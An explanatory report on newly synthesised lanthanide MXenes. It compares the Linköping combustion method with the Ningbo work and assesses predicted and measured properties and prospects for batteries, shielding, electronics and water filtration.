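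Lanthanides have additional electrons, called f-electrons, which stay close to their atoms. In the Linköping calculations, these electrons lie about 6 electronvolts below the energies that matter for conduction in Nd2CF2 and about 10 below in Gd2CF2, so they add magnetism but not conductivity.

Most of the 45 compounds the Linköping team calculated have a band gap between 1 and 2 electronvolts, a useful range for transistors and solar cells. The preprint is inconsistent about which compounds are semiconductors. In one place it describes all of them as semiconductors except Ce2CCl2 and Ce2CBr2, but elsewhere it describes the cerium and ytterbium compounds as half-metals, which conduct electrons of one magnetic orientation and block those of the other. Half-metals are not semiconductors, so the number of predicted semiconductors could be anywhere from 39 to 43.

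Measured gaps for the related chlorides are less settled. In their 2024 preprint, Fang and colleagues reported gaps of 0.32 to 1.22 electronvolts for chlorides and bromides of six lanthanides. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Sublayer Chemistry Enables Semiconducting and Magnetic Lanthanide MXenes* (2026), a summary of the team's final paper in *Nature*, gives 1.26 to 1.71 electronvolts. Purer samples or a different way of analysing the absorption data could account for the increase, but the summary does not explain it. The newer values fit the Linköping calculations much better. They also cast some doubt on the 2024 calculation for Gd2CCl2, which gave 0.38 electronvolts and seemed to match a measured 0.39.

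In the Nature work, the resistivities measured at room temperature ranged from 0.329 to 36.1 ohm-centimetres. Even the best of these materials therefore conducts about 8,000 times worse than a good film of titanium carbide MXene.

### Predicted and measured magnetism

In a ferromagnet, such as iron, the magnetic moments of the atoms point the same way and add up. In an antiferromagnet they point in opposite directions and cancel. Either kind of order disappears above a certain temperature, called the Curie temperature for a ferromagnet and the Néel temperature for an antiferromagnet.

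Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues calculated the energies of several magnetic arrangements for each compound and took the one with the lowest energy as its natural state. They predicted that compounds of yttrium, lanthanum and lutetium are non-magnetic, because they have no unpaired f-electrons. Those of cerium, neodymium, erbium and ytterbium were predicted to be ferromagnetic, and the rest antiferromagnetic. The halogen made little difference. Of the 14 lanthanide compounds the team made, the calculations predict ferromagnetism only in the two that contain neodymium.

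The preprint cites one experimental confirmation. In 1992, Cockcroft, Kremer and colleagues found that Ho2CF2 becomes antiferromagnetic below 3.7 kelvin, which matches the prediction for holmium.

The Ningbo measurements match the Linköping calculations much less closely. Fang and colleagues found ferromagnetism in compounds of gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium and erbium, with Curie temperatures between 36 and 60 kelvin. Of these five metals, the Linköping calculations give a ferromagnet only for erbium. The two teams' calculations also conflict. The Ningbo team calculated a ferromagnetic state for Gd2CCl2, while the Linköping team calculated that gadolinium compounds are antiferromagnetic whatever the halogen.

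It is hard to tell which team is right. The thermal energy per atom is only about 0.0003 electronvolts at 3.7 kelvin and 0.005 at 60 kelvin, so a small error in a calculation can reverse the answer. The measurements are also uncertain, because a little ferromagnetic impurity in the powder can dominate the signal from an antiferromagnet, which produces almost no magnetisation of its own. Another possibility is that the halogen matters more than the Linköping calculations suggest, in which case holmium fluoride and holmium chloride could behave differently. Neutron diffraction, which detects the directions of magnetic moments inside a crystal, could settle the question if someone measured clean samples of both.

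Linköping University's announcement says that rare-earth metals mean MXenes "can also become magnetic". It mentions no ordering temperature or magnetic measurement, so there is no sign that the *Science* version added any. The two authors who joined after the preprint may have contributed new experiments, but the announcement does not describe their part. The highest ordering temperature from Ningbo, 60 kelvin, is colder than liquid nitrogen.

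### What air does to the powders

The team stored its powders in argon and photographed them as they aged in air for up to a month. Fresh Tm2CF2 is green, but in air it slowly turns light red and visibly swells, which the team attributes to a reaction with oxygen or moisture.

The damage seems to start at the surface. The thulium compound contained very little oxygen after about ten seconds in air, while it was being moved into the microscope. X-rays still detected some of the MXene after a month, but this is limited evidence that the compound is stable, because an X-ray pattern can show a compound even when much of it has gone. The powder also swells and changes colour, which shows that it has reacted substantially.

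### The 45 calculated compounds

The team's DFT survey covered yttrium and 14 lanthanides, each with fluorine, chlorine and bromine. It left out promethium, which is radioactive and scarce. To count as stable, a compound had to pass three tests:

- its energy could be no more than 0.2 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable mixture of competing compounds;
- its atoms had to vibrate around their positions when disturbed, not drift off to new ones;
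- the crystal had to resist being stretched or sheared.

Of the 45 compounds, 43 passed. La2CCl2 and La2CBr2 failed because of their vibrations.

The energy limit is generous. A formula unit of Pr2CBr2 has five atoms, so the compound could meet the limit with one electronvolt more energy per formula unit than its competitors. Such a compound can exist, but it has to form faster than its competitors and then not turn into them. To support the limit, the team notes that it made four bromides with energies above zero: Pr2CBr2 at 0.12 electronvolts per atom, Tb2CBr2 at 0.09, Gd2CBr2 at 0.08 and Ho2CBr2 at 0.07. These results justify a limit of about 0.12, but they are little evidence that a compound at 0.19 could be made.

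Stability may also depend on the size of the metal atoms. Praseodymium has the largest atoms of the four metals and its bromide is the least stable, while lanthanum, whose atoms are larger still, did not form a MXene at all. Fang and colleagues had similarly found in the laboratory that the lanthanides from lanthanum to europium do not readily form MXenes and tend to produce three-dimensional crystals, such as La3CBr3. Yet the Linköping team made bromide MXenes of praseodymium, neodymium and samarium, which all belong to that group. Combustion may have helped, because a small sample heats and cools quickly, which could preserve a compound that slow heating would destroy. Wang and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, saw something similar with Ti2CCl2, which forms faster than ordinary titanium carbide but partly turns into it during long heating at 950 °C.

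The team subtracted the 17 compounds it had made, which left 26 for others to try. These are all the fluorides, chlorides and bromides of cerium, europium, dysprosium, erbium, ytterbium and lutetium, the chlorides of the other seven lanthanides the team had worked with, and La2CF2. But chemists had already made at least seven of the 26. Gd2CCl2 and Lu2CCl2 are in the Treasure Chest, and Fang and colleagues had described Er2CBr2 and the chlorides of terbium, dysprosium, holmium and erbium. That leaves at most 19 that nobody is known to have made.

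### Is the method scalable, and is it safer?

Several groups have been trying to make MXenes without hydrofluoric acid, and the Linköping method looks less unusual beside theirs.

Wang and colleagues made Ti2CCl2 by heating titanium, graphite and titanium chloride together. It began to form at about 850 °C, and the yield was highest at 950 °C. The reaction took two hours, and extending it to ten days hardly changed the result. Each batch produced several grams, plus a titanium carbide by-product that the team could remove. They also used chemical vapour deposition, in which hot gases react at a surface. In 15 minutes, methane and titanium chloride covered a titanium foil with a dense layer of upright MXene sheets. As the layer grew, parts of it bulged, detached as tiny spheres and exposed fresh metal, so growth could continue.

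Another Chicago method is closer to the Linköping recipe. The University of Chicago's *Research reinvents MXene synthesis* presents it as faster than etching and much cheaper. The underlying paper, which the university cites in a separate article, describes using "molecular organohalides" to make MXenes directly. Organohalides are compounds of carbon and halogens, a class that includes the carbon tetrabromide and hexachloroethane that the Linköping team used.

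James Tour's laboratory at Rice University in Texas has used flash Joule heating, which sends a strong current through a material to heat it very quickly. Rice University's *Rice lab develops new technique for rapid production of advanced materials* describes this as a replacement for the long acid treatment. The Linköping method uses electricity only to light the mixture, so it should need less power per gram. But the Rice method lets the operator control the heating, whereas a combustion front is hard to adjust once it has started.

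Etching has improved as well. *Triphasic synthesis of MXenes with uniform and controlled halogen terminations* (2026) describes a process that uses iodine and molten salts to cover the sheets with only the chosen halogens. The resulting Ti3C2Cl2 conducted electricity 160 times better than a conventional version with a mix of chlorine and oxygen on its surfaces. Any new method will therefore look better if it is compared only with hydrofluoric acid and not with the best current alternatives.

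The case for scaling up SHS is mostly that it is quick, needs little equipment and has an industrial history with other materials. But the preprint describes pellets and a lidded crucible, which are far from a production run. A larger batch loses heat more slowly, so it should run hotter and build up more gas, and those conditions halved the purity of the pressed pellets in the bromide experiments. Cost is another problem, and a better recipe can't remove it, because yttrium makes up 78 per cent of the weight of Y2CF2, and thulium, one of the scarcest rare earths, makes up 87 per cent of Tm2CF2.

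The university says the method needs "significantly fewer hazardous chemicals and less water". This is fair compared with hydrofluoric acid etching, because the reaction uses no acid bath and produces no acidic waste water. But PTFE breaks down into flammable and toxic gases, carbon tetrabromide releases bromine, and hexachloroethane releases chlorine. A closed vessel can contain them, and most of the halogen should end up in the product, but a factory would have to plan for a leak.

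The processes also end at different stages. SHS produces stacks of sheets mixed with by-products, and users who want single sheets would still have to purify and separate them. Wang and colleagues did this for Ti2CCl2 using butyllithium, which can catch fire in air, and then an organic solvent. A full comparison would have to include these steps.

A more basic limit is that SHS has so far made only yttrium and lanthanide MXenes, not the titanium carbide that most proposed applications use. The team has found a fast way to make a new group of MXenes, but it is not yet clear whether the method can replace acid for making the older ones.

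### Who made lanthanide MXenes first?

The Ningbo team has the better claim. It posted its preprint in October 2024 and published its *Nature* paper on 22 July 2026, before the Linköping preprint appeared in August 2026. It also described its products as lanthanide MXenes from the start.

Its method has two steps. The first produces a layered lanthanide chloride with one chlorine atom per metal atom. For erbium, the reaction is:

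2 Er + CuCl2 → 2 ErCl + Cu

Each sheet of erbium chloride has two layers of metal between two layers of chlorine. Loosely held electrons, rather than atoms, fill the gap between the metal layers. When the team heated the chloride with graphite, carbon atoms took up these electrons, became negatively charged and moved into the gaps, forming Er2CCl2. X-ray measurements during the reaction showed the chloride forming between 230 and 670 °C and the carbon entering at higher temperatures. When the team used two or three chlorine atoms per erbium atom, some of the graphite did not react.

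The team also tried other elements in the gap. Oxygen and sulfur entered it, but they tended to settle among four metal atoms, whereas carbon sits among six. This is a problem for the Linköping team's suggestion that rare-earth metals might hold sulfur in the middle of a MXene sheet.

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues claim to have added seven metals to the MXene family: praseodymium, neodymium, samarium, gadolinium, terbium, holmium and thulium. The Ningbo team had already made MXenes from gadolinium, terbium and holmium, so the claim holds only for the other four.

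The count of 11 new compounds is more certain, because the Ningbo team made no fluorides and did not report the lighter lanthanides. Only Tb2CBr2 and Ho2CBr2 are in doubt, because the Ningbo preprint's general formula covers them. Between 9 and 11 of the Linköping compounds were new in August 2026, depending on how one reads that formula.

The Ningbo count may need a similar correction. The Chinese Academy of Sciences credits the team with six previously unreported lanthanide MXenes. If these are the chlorides of the six metals in the 2024 preprint, only four were new, because Gd2CCl2 and Lu2CCl2 had already been reported.

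Other groups had also been studying rare-earth MXenes. In *Two-Dimensional Half-Metallic and Semiconducting Lanthanide-Based MXenes*, Bai, Xue and colleagues (2022) calculated the properties of carbides of 12 lanthanides, both bare and with fluorine or hydroxyl on their surfaces. The 12 include all seven metals that the Linköping team later used. Qing Huang, a co-author, went on to lead the Ningbo work. In *Synthesis of Novel Rare-Earth MXenes Using Density Functional Theory*, Nykiel, Bedford and colleagues (2025) at Purdue University presented a project to find rare-earth MXenes with the help of calculations, hoping to obtain two-dimensional magnets.

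Researchers therefore didn't need data mining to think of lanthanide MXenes, or even to make the first ones. The old compounds alone also didn't point to praseodymium, neodymium or samarium, since none of the carbide halides in the Treasure Chest contains a lanthanide lighter than gadolinium.

The search probably helped the Linköping team choose its targets. It showed that fluorides and bromides of this type occur across the rare earths, and gave the team a reason to test the whole row, including metals that the Ningbo results would have discouraged it from trying.

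## What does the result suggest for energy storage and communications?

In the August preprint, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues do not describe testing their compounds in a battery, a capacitor, an antenna or a shield against radio waves. Linköping University mentions no such tests in its announcement of the *Science* version either.

Nguyen and Nguyen point out that shielding needs high conductivity, while batteries may depend more on surface reactions and on how easily ions enter the material. Most of the rediscovered and new compounds conduct too poorly for shields and antennas, and most are too heavy to store much lithium per gram. The best lead is probably for fluoride-ion batteries and comes from Y2CF2, which chemists already knew as a MXene-like compound.

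### How a MXene electrode stores charge

A rechargeable cell has two electrodes separated by an electrolyte that lets ions through but not electrons. In a lithium cell, charging pushes electrons into the negative electrode, and lithium ions move in from the electrolyte to balance them. The electrode holds more charge if it has more sites for ions, and it charges faster if ions and electrons both move through it easily.

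In a MXene electrode, ions move between the sheets and electrons spread through the metal carbide. Lithium ions lodge in the gaps, a process called intercalation. In acid, titanium carbide also stores charge through a surface reaction in which hydrogen ions attach to oxygen terminations and nearby titanium atoms take up the electrons. This reaction stores charge almost as fast as an ordinary capacitor, in which ions only gather beside a charged surface, and it stores more.

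The usual benchmarks for titanium carbide are several years old and are not current records. Ghidiu, Lukatskaya and colleagues reported 245 farads per gram in 2014, with no measurable loss after 10,000 cycles. In 2017 Lukatskaya and colleagues measured 210 farads per gram in a porous film while sweeping the voltage at 10 volts per second. Over a one-volt range, the film therefore stored about 58 milliampere-hours (mAh) per gram in a tenth of a second. Graphite, the usual negative electrode in lithium-ion batteries, can hold 372 mAh per gram but takes many minutes to fill.

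Those electrodes consisted largely of separated flakes, whereas the Linköping powders are stacks, which ions can enter only from the edges. One remedy is to grow the sheets upright. MRSEC's *Direct Synthesis and CVD of 2D MXenes*, a summary from a US network of materials research centres, describes the University of Chicago's upright sheets as ideal for batteries and capacitors. Wang and colleagues' paper on that work also reports excellent lithium storage, so MXenes made without acid etching can make good electrodes.

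### Lithium and the cost of heavy atoms

The rare-earth carbides conduct poorly. Even the most conductive lanthanide MXene from Ningbo is about 8,000 times less conductive than a good titanium carbide film. That doesn't rule out using them in batteries, since lithium iron phosphate, a standard positive electrode material, conducts far worse still, and manufacturers compensate by coating its grains with carbon. But a rare-earth MXene electrode would probably lose some of the charging speed that makes MXenes interesting for batteries.

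Weight is harder to get round. One mole of electrons carries 26,801 mAh of charge, so a compound that stores n lithium ions per formula unit has a theoretical capacity of

capacity (mAh per gram) = n × 26,801 ÷ M

where M is the mass of one mole in grams. For Ti2CCl2, M is 2 × 47.87 for titanium, 12.01 for carbon and 2 × 35.45 for chlorine, or 178.7 in total. With one lithium ion per formula unit, the capacity is 150 mAh per gram. For Gd2CCl2, M is 397.4 and the capacity is 67. The same calculation for some related compounds gives:

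| Compound | Mass of one mole, grams | Capacity for one lithium ion, mAh per gram |
|---|---|---|
| Sc2CCl2 | 172.8 | 155 |
| Ti2CCl2 | 178.7 | 150 |
| Y2CCl2 | 260.7 | 103 |
| Gd2CCl2 | 397.4 | 67 |
| Gd2CBr2 | 486.3 | 55 |

One lithium ion per formula unit is only a convenient basis for comparison, and the real number could be higher or lower. But to match Ti2CCl2's capacity per gram, Gd2CCl2 would have to take up 2.2 lithium ions for every one in the titanium compound. The disadvantage is smaller per litre, because a gadolinium atom is more than three times as heavy as a titanium atom but not nearly three times as big. A stationary battery could tolerate the extra weight better than a car or a phone, but its buyers care a great deal about cost, which is a problem for rare-earth metals.

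The bromides have wider gaps than the fluorides, which leaves more room for ions. But bromine is heavy, so the compounds with the most room also have some of the lowest capacities.

There is some evidence that lithium can enter sheets of this kind. Corbett's group put it between the layers of carbon-containing yttrium chlorides, but only at 950 °C. A battery has to move lithium in and out thousands of times at room temperature. Each lithium ion also brings an electron, which in Y2CCl2 would have to go into states above the band gap. In Ti2CCl2, the electron can go into lower-energy states on the titanium.

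The fast surface reaction in acid looks even less promising. It needs oxygen on the surface, where these compounds have halogens, and water is likely to attack the compounds. Sc2CCl2 is the only rare-earth carbide in the table that is as light as its titanium counterpart, but scandium is scarce and expensive. For lithium storage, the rediscovered carbides offer little obvious advantage over existing titanium MXenes.

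### Fluoride-ion batteries

A fluoride-ion battery moves negative fluoride ions between its electrodes instead of positive lithium ions. Its theoretical energy density is high because a metal atom can exchange two or three electrons as it gains or loses fluorine. But a solid metal electrode has to turn into a metal fluoride and back, and it swells and shrinks each time. *Development of Intercalation Anode Materials for Fluoride-ion Batteries*, a conference abstract, reports swelling of 47 per cent for lanthanum, 64 for cerium and 40 for magnesium, and attributes their poor performance over repeated cycles to this swelling.

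Yttrium carbide, Y2C, might avoid this. It is a stack of the same metal–carbon–metal sheets as Y2CF2, but without the fluorine. With no fluorine to take them, two electrons per formula unit stay loose in the spaces between the sheets. When the battery discharges, fluoride ions move into those spaces and the two electrons leave through the circuit:

Y2C + 2 F⁻ → Y2CF2 + 2 e⁻

Charging removes the fluoride. The sheets stay intact throughout, much as the layers of lithium cobalt oxide do in a lithium-ion battery. *Intercalation Reaction of Y2C as an Anode Material for Fluoride-Ion Batteries* cites calculations in which the volume changes by only 8 per cent, but notes that nobody had yet reported the reaction in an experiment.

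Tojigamori, Matsui and colleagues then published *Fluorination/Defluorination Behavior of Y2C in Fluoride-Ion Battery Anodes* in 2024. The *Development of Intercalation Anode Materials for Fluoride-ion Batteries* abstract, by researchers who had worked on Y2C themselves, says that it takes up fluorine reversibly, with a high capacity that corresponds to two electrons. The theoretical value follows from the same arithmetic as for lithium, using the mass of the electrode before it takes up fluorine:

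| Electrode | Product | Theoretical capacity, mAh per gram | Swelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | MgF2 | 2,205 | 40% |
| Lanthanum | LaF3 | 579 | 47% |
| Cerium | CeF3 | 574 | 64% |
| Y2C | Y2CF2 | 282 | 8%, calculated |
| Gd2C | Gd2CF2 | 164 | no figure |

Y2C therefore has about half of lanthanum's capacity but only about a sixth of the swelling. That could be a good tradeoff, because a high theoretical capacity is of little use if the electrode cracks after a few cycles.

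The Linköping preprint cites the 2024 battery paper only to explain why yttrium fluoride, YF3, forms as an impurity. The battery paper is more relevant than that, because the Linköping team's combustion method makes Y2CF2, the discharged form of the Y2C electrode, in about five minutes. A manufacturer could assemble the battery with Y2CF2 and then charge it, as lithium-ion manufacturers do. Y2CF2 is probably also easier to handle than Y2C, whose loose electrons should make it more reactive.

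One obstacle is that the electrode turns from a metal into a semiconductor with a gap of about 2 electronvolts as it fills with fluorine, so it needs a conducting additive. Carbon is the usual choice, but *High Capacity Intercalation Based Anodes for Solid-State Fluoride-Ion-Batteries* (2025) reports that side reactions involving carbon had badly affected earlier electrodes of this general type, making them less reversible and wasting voltage. Its electrodes used copper instead. The Linköping recipe reaches 90 per cent purity by adding extra carbon, and any carbon left over in the powder could cause the same problems.

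The YF3 impurity may also point to a risk for batteries. If a cell drives too much fluorine into the electrode, yttrium could leave the sheets and form YF3, and the layered structure might not come back on charging. A subtler problem is that the layers in Y2C and Y2CF2 are stacked differently. Either the sheets have to slide as fluorine enters, or the battery produces Y2CF2 with a different stacking from the combustion product. In the second case, an electrode built from combustion powder might behave differently from one that starts as Y2C.

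The five new lanthanide fluorides add less than they might seem to. Their metals are all heavier than yttrium, and their theoretical capacities as fluoride-ion electrodes range from 153 mAh per gram for thulium to 182 for praseodymium. One of them might let fluoride move faster or give a better voltage, but nobody has published measurements showing this. Researchers have moved on to other hosts, including the titanium oxides named in the title of the later abstract, and titanium is much lighter and cheaper than any rare earth.

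A fair test would use Y2CF2 made by combustion with a copper additive in a solid-state fluoride cell. The researchers would charge and discharge it about a hundred times while taking X-ray patterns, and run a second cell that starts from ordinary Y2C. The idea would be worth pursuing if the cell kept most of the 282 mAh per gram, the spacing between the sheets returned to its starting value in each cycle, and the amount of YF3 did not grow. If YF3 built up steadily, making the powder faster would help little.

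### Shielding and antennas

Electronic circuits give off radio waves that can disturb other circuits nearby. A shield stops these waves because its mobile electrons move with each wave's electric field. This motion reflects much of the wave and turns some of the rest into heat. In an antenna, a transmitter drives a current back and forth along a conductor, which gives off waves, and any resistance in the conductor wastes power as heat. Shields and antennas therefore both depend on metallic conductivity.

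Engineers measure shielding in decibels. A 20-decibel shield blocks 99 per cent of a wave's power, and a 40-decibel shield blocks 99.99 per cent. In a 2020 paper on single-layer MXene films, which the Linköping preprint cites, Yun, Kim and colleagues found that one layer of titanium carbide flakes blocked about 20 per cent and that 24 layers, together 55 nanometres thick, reached 20 decibels. In 2018 Sarycheva, Polemi and colleagues sprayed titanium carbide antennas as thin as 100 nanometres that reflected less than a tenth of the power fed to them. Low reflection alone doesn't prove that an antenna is efficient, because an antenna that wastes power as heat can also reflect little.

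For a film thinner than the depth to which the wave penetrates, a simple formula gives the shielding:

shielding (decibels) = 20 × log10(1 + 377 × σ × t ÷ 2)

Here σ is the conductivity in siemens per metre, t is the thickness in metres, and 377 ohms is the impedance of empty space to radio waves. The table applies the formula to the best titanium carbide films and to the lowest resistivity that the Chinese Academy of Sciences reports for the Ningbo lanthanide MXenes, 0.329 ohm-centimetres. The last row gives the end-to-end resistance of a printed strip 62 millimetres long, 5 millimetres wide and 8 micrometres thick, about the right size for a simple Wi-Fi antenna.

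| Quantity | Titanium carbide | Best lanthanide MXene |
|---|---|---|
| Conductivity, siemens per centimetre | 24,000 | 3 |
| Shielding by a 1-micrometre film, decibels | 53 | 0.5 |
| Thickness needed for 20 decibels | 20 nanometres | 0.16 millimetres |
| Resistance of the antenna strip, ohms | 0.65 | 5,100 |

The lanthanide film would let about 90 per cent of the wave's power through. The antenna would turn nearly all its power into heat, because the strip would have a resistance of 5,100 ohms, while an antenna of this type radiates power as if it were a resistor of about 73 ohms. The comparison slightly favours titanium carbide, since 24,000 siemens per centimetre is a best case and Yun and colleagues needed a thickness of 55 nanometres, not 20, to reach 20 decibels, but this hardly matters when the gap is 8,000-fold.

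The rest of the Treasure Chest contains some better candidates. Counting electrons, as for Y2CF2, gives a rough guide to which compounds are metals. In Zr2CBr2, the two zirconium atoms supply eight electrons, carbon takes four and the bromines take two, which leaves two to carry current. Zr2NCl2 has three left over, and Sc2NCl2 has one. The three phosphide halides and two phosphide tellurides also have electrons left over. Eight of the 38 old compounds, none of which the team remade, may therefore be metallic, although a leftover electron can get stuck on one atom and carry no current.

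Even these MXenes would have to compete with titanium carbide, which already works well and mixes with water to make an ink. A simple first check would be to measure the conductivity of a pressed pellet of Zr2CBr2. If it were far lower than that of titanium carbide pressed in the same way, there would be little reason to continue.

### Transistors and light detectors

A transistor, the switch from which engineers build processors, needs a band gap, although one doesn't help an antenna. A voltage on one of the transistor's contacts, the gate, turns the current between two others on and off. A metal such as titanium carbide makes a poor switch because it always conducts. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues suggest transistors as one use for their compounds, and Xia and Huang mention low-power logic and high-frequency communications in connection with the Ningbo materials.

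Besides a suitable gap, a transistor needs a material that electrons can move through quickly and a gate that can stop them. The Ningbo resistivities raise some doubt about whether a gate could do this. The highest is only 36.1 ohm-centimetres, whereas pure silicon, which has a smaller gap, has a resistivity of roughly 230,000. A clean semiconductor with a wider gap should normally resist current even more strongly than silicon. The Ningbo samples therefore probably contain defects or impurities that supply extra electrons, which could make a transistor hard to turn off. Cleaner crystals might solve this, as they did for other semiconductors.

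A semiconductor can also detect light, because light with enough energy lifts electrons across the gap and lets a current flow. The longest wavelength it can detect, in nanometres, is about 1,240 divided by the gap in electronvolts. Y2CF2 has a measured gap of 2.09 electronvolts, so its limit is 593 nanometres, which is yellow light. Long-distance optical fibres carry light at about 1,310 and 1,550 nanometres, so detecting it requires a gap below 0.95 or 0.80 electronvolts, respectively.

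The smallest band gaps in the 2024 Ningbo preprint by Fang and colleagues would have suited long-distance fibres, but the larger gaps in the *Nature* version would not. With those gaps, the longest wavelength the materials can absorb is between about 725 and 985 nanometres, depending on the material. Some could still detect the 850-nanometre light that data centres use over short distances, but silicon already does that.

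Absorption also depends on whether the gap is direct or indirect. In a material with an indirect gap, an electron usually needs a crystal vibration as well as light to cross the gap, so thin layers absorb weakly when the light's energy is just above the gap. Fang and colleagues calculated that stacked Gd2CCl2 has an indirect gap but a single sheet has a direct one, as happens in molybdenum disulfide, a well-studied layered semiconductor. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues are less concerned about stacks because, in their calculations for the compounds with indirect gaps, the direct gap is only slightly larger. Gd2CF2, for example, has an indirect gap of 1.86 electronvolts and a direct gap very close to that.

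### Magnetism at working temperatures

Spin-based electronics, or spintronics, uses the magnetic orientation of electrons as well as their charge. Spintronic computer memories already exist and keep their data when the power is off. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues suggest using their materials in magnetic memories, and the half-metals among them in spin filters, which pass electrons of only one orientation. But the team has not made any of the cerium and ytterbium compounds it names as half-metals.

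For ordinary electronics, the magnetic order has to last across the device's full operating temperature range. Industrial chips commonly have to run from −40 to 85 °C (233 to 358 kelvin), so the Curie temperature should be comfortably above 358 kelvin. The highest that the Ningbo team measured was 60 kelvin. A researcher interviewed in Graphene Flagship's *Meet the MXenes; the youngest family of layered materials* said the Curie temperatures in an earlier project on rare-earth MXenes were "too low for widespread applications". The example given, a crystal containing molybdenum and cerium, loses its ferromagnetism above −262 °C (11 kelvin).

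The f-electrons that make lanthanides magnetic barely overlap with those of neighbouring atoms. In gadolinium metal, mobile electrons carry the magnetic interaction between atoms, and the metal stays ferromagnetic almost to room temperature. The lanthanide MXenes lack those mobile electrons, so the chemistry that makes them semiconductors also tends to keep their magnetism weak.

Changing the surface atoms might get round this, but the material would lose its gap. *Near-room-temperature easy-plane p-orbital ferromagnetism in half-metallic monolayer La2CO2* (2026) calculates that a single sheet of lanthanum carbide covered with oxygen would stay ferromagnetic up to 283 kelvin, or 10 °C, which is still too low for a phone. Two oxygen atoms take up four electrons, while two halogen atoms take up only two, so the carbon is left short of electrons and its remaining ones can move. The magnetism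 comes from those electrons instead of from f-electrons. The compound is also not in the Treasure Chest, and the Linköping team could not count on lanthanum, because its calculations found two of the three lanthanum carbide halides unstable.

The known compounds could more realistically be used in devices that already run cold. Xia and Huang mention quantum computing, and many quantum processors work at a small fraction of a kelvin, where even Ho2CF2 would be magnetically ordered. It is unclear whether such a machine would have any use for the material, and nobody seems to have proposed a specific part that needs one of these MXenes so far.

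One experiment could test most of the possible electronic uses together. Researchers would peel a thin flake from a crystal of Tb2CBr2 or Ho2CBr2 under argon, seal it against air, and attach contacts and a gate. They would then measure how much the gate changes the current, which colours of light produce a current, and how the resistance responds to a magnetic field as the flake cools. A switch for digital logic should carry at least 10,000 times more current when on than when off. If a clean flake fell far short of that ratio, and was magnetic only below 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, these compounds would remain interesting mainly to physicists who study magnetism at low temperatures.

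## What does the result suggest for water filtration and biomedicine?

The result suggests very little so far, because neither Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues in their preprint nor Linköping University in its announcement of the *Science* version describes a test in a water filter or with living cells. The only reason the university gives for suggesting either use is that many different reactions can take place between the layers.

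Water filtration and biomedicine both need a material that survives in water and releases nothing harmful. The new carbide halides will probably break down in water unless someone finds a way to protect them. The oxysulfides should last longer, but they don't seem to form sheets, so they would make poor membranes. The best prospect for the oxysulfides is medical imaging, where researchers were testing Gd2O2S particles long before anyone called the compound a MXene.

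### How a MXene membrane works

Researchers usually make a MXene membrane by drawing a suspension of separated flakes through a porous plastic support. The flakes settle flat and overlap like roof tiles, so water has to pass through the narrow channels between them. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure–transport relationships in MXene-based membranes*, describe three effects that together determine what else gets through:

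- Size: molecules wider than the channel stay behind.
- Charge: titanium carbide flakes are negative and repel negative ions. Positive ions stay behind with them, because the water on each side has to remain electrically neutral.
- Confinement: an ion in water carries a shell of water molecules, and shedding part of that shell to enter a channel takes energy.

X-ray measurements give the distance from one sheet to the next, which includes the thickness of one sheet. A titanium carbide sheet is about 0.95 nanometres thick with its terminations, so a spacing of 1.31 nanometres leaves a channel of about 0.36 nanometres, slightly wider than a water molecule, which is roughly 0.28 nanometres across.

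MXenes can also remove metals by adsorption, in which dissolved ions stick to the surface. Khan and colleagues cite an uptake of 383 milligrams of lead per gram for a composite of MXene and alginate, a gel from seaweed. Alginate binds lead well by itself, so the MXene probably accounts for only part of that uptake. An adsorbent also fills up and must then be washed or replaced, whereas a membrane keeps working as long as it stays intact and clean.

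### Two recent membranes

Textile factories discharge water that contains both dye and salt. In *Stable Ti3C2 MXene-Based Nanofiltration Membrane Prepared by Bridging*, Zhang and Qiu (2025) describe a titanium carbide membrane that holds back the dye and lets the salt through. They mixed titanium carbide flakes with polyethyleneimine, a positively charged polymer that ties the flakes together, and coated the support with a sticky polymer to keep the flakes on it. They then ran water containing 100 parts per million of methyl blue dye across this membrane and a plain titanium carbide one, each at 3 bar for 72 hours.

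| Measurement | Plain membrane | Membrane with polymers |
|---|---|---|
| Sheet spacing when dry, nanometres | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| Sheet spacing when wet, nanometres | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Water flow at the start, litres per square metre per hour per bar | 53 | 114 |
| Dye held back at the start | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Dye held back after 72 hours | 20% | no lower than at the start |

The plain membrane failed because its channels widened and its flakes came away from the support. The channel width, which is the spacing between sheets minus the thickness of a sheet, grew from about 0.36 to 0.52 nanometres. That is an increase of about 44%, a larger percentage than the increase in the spacing itself.

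Tests with other dyes showed the effect of charge. The membrane held back 56 per cent of methyl orange, which is negatively charged, and 82 per cent of methylene blue, which is positively charged, although the two dyes have almost the same molecular mass. The polymer had given the flakes a positive charge, so they repelled methylene blue more strongly.

The salt results are harder to explain by channel width alone. A sodium ion with its water shell is about 0.7 nanometres across, wider than the 0.4-nanometre channels in the wet membrane, yet the membrane held back less than 10 per cent of the salts. Much of the flow probably takes wider routes, such as wrinkles in the flakes and gaps at their edges. If so, the sheet spacing of a new MXene would not be enough to predict how well it filters.

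The test area was only 3.14 square centimetres. In *Large‐Scale MXene Membrane Fabrication via Nonsolvent Phase Separation*, Dadashi Firouzjaei, Zandi and colleagues (2026) made a sheet of 1.65 square metres on a machine that casts 2.5 metres a minute. They stirred titanium carbide flakes into dissolved polysulfone, a common membrane plastic, spread the mixture on polyester and passed it through a water bath, where the plastic hardened into a porous layer. The membrane let through 206 litres of water per square metre per hour, 31 per cent more than plain polysulfone, and held back 97.6 per cent of humic acid, a brown product of decaying plants. Results from three batches differed by less than 5 per cent.

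In this design, the plastic filters the water. The flakes made up 1 per cent of the casting mixture and lay below the surface, where they helped to form larger and better-connected pores. The design is easier to manufacture than a stack of flakes, but it makes much less use of a MXene's special properties, and other water-attracting particles could have a similar effect.

### Swelling and oxidation

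Stacks whose layers have not been separated can swell too. *Self-supported bulk MXene electrodes for electrochemical hydrogen applications* (2025) is the more relevant study here because its pellets consist of multilayer powder, as the Linköping products do. It reports that water left between the layers helps ions and more water to enter, after which the pellets swell, break apart and oxidise. Some of that water leaves only at 500 to 600 °C. Powders made by combustion have an advantage because they have never been in water, but they would lose that advantage in a filter.

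Oxidation destroys the sheets by slowly turning titanium carbide into titanium dioxide and carbon. It starts at edges and defects, and a membrane of thin flakes has many edges. Nguyen and Nguyen list biological environments among the conditions where oxidation is a major barrier.

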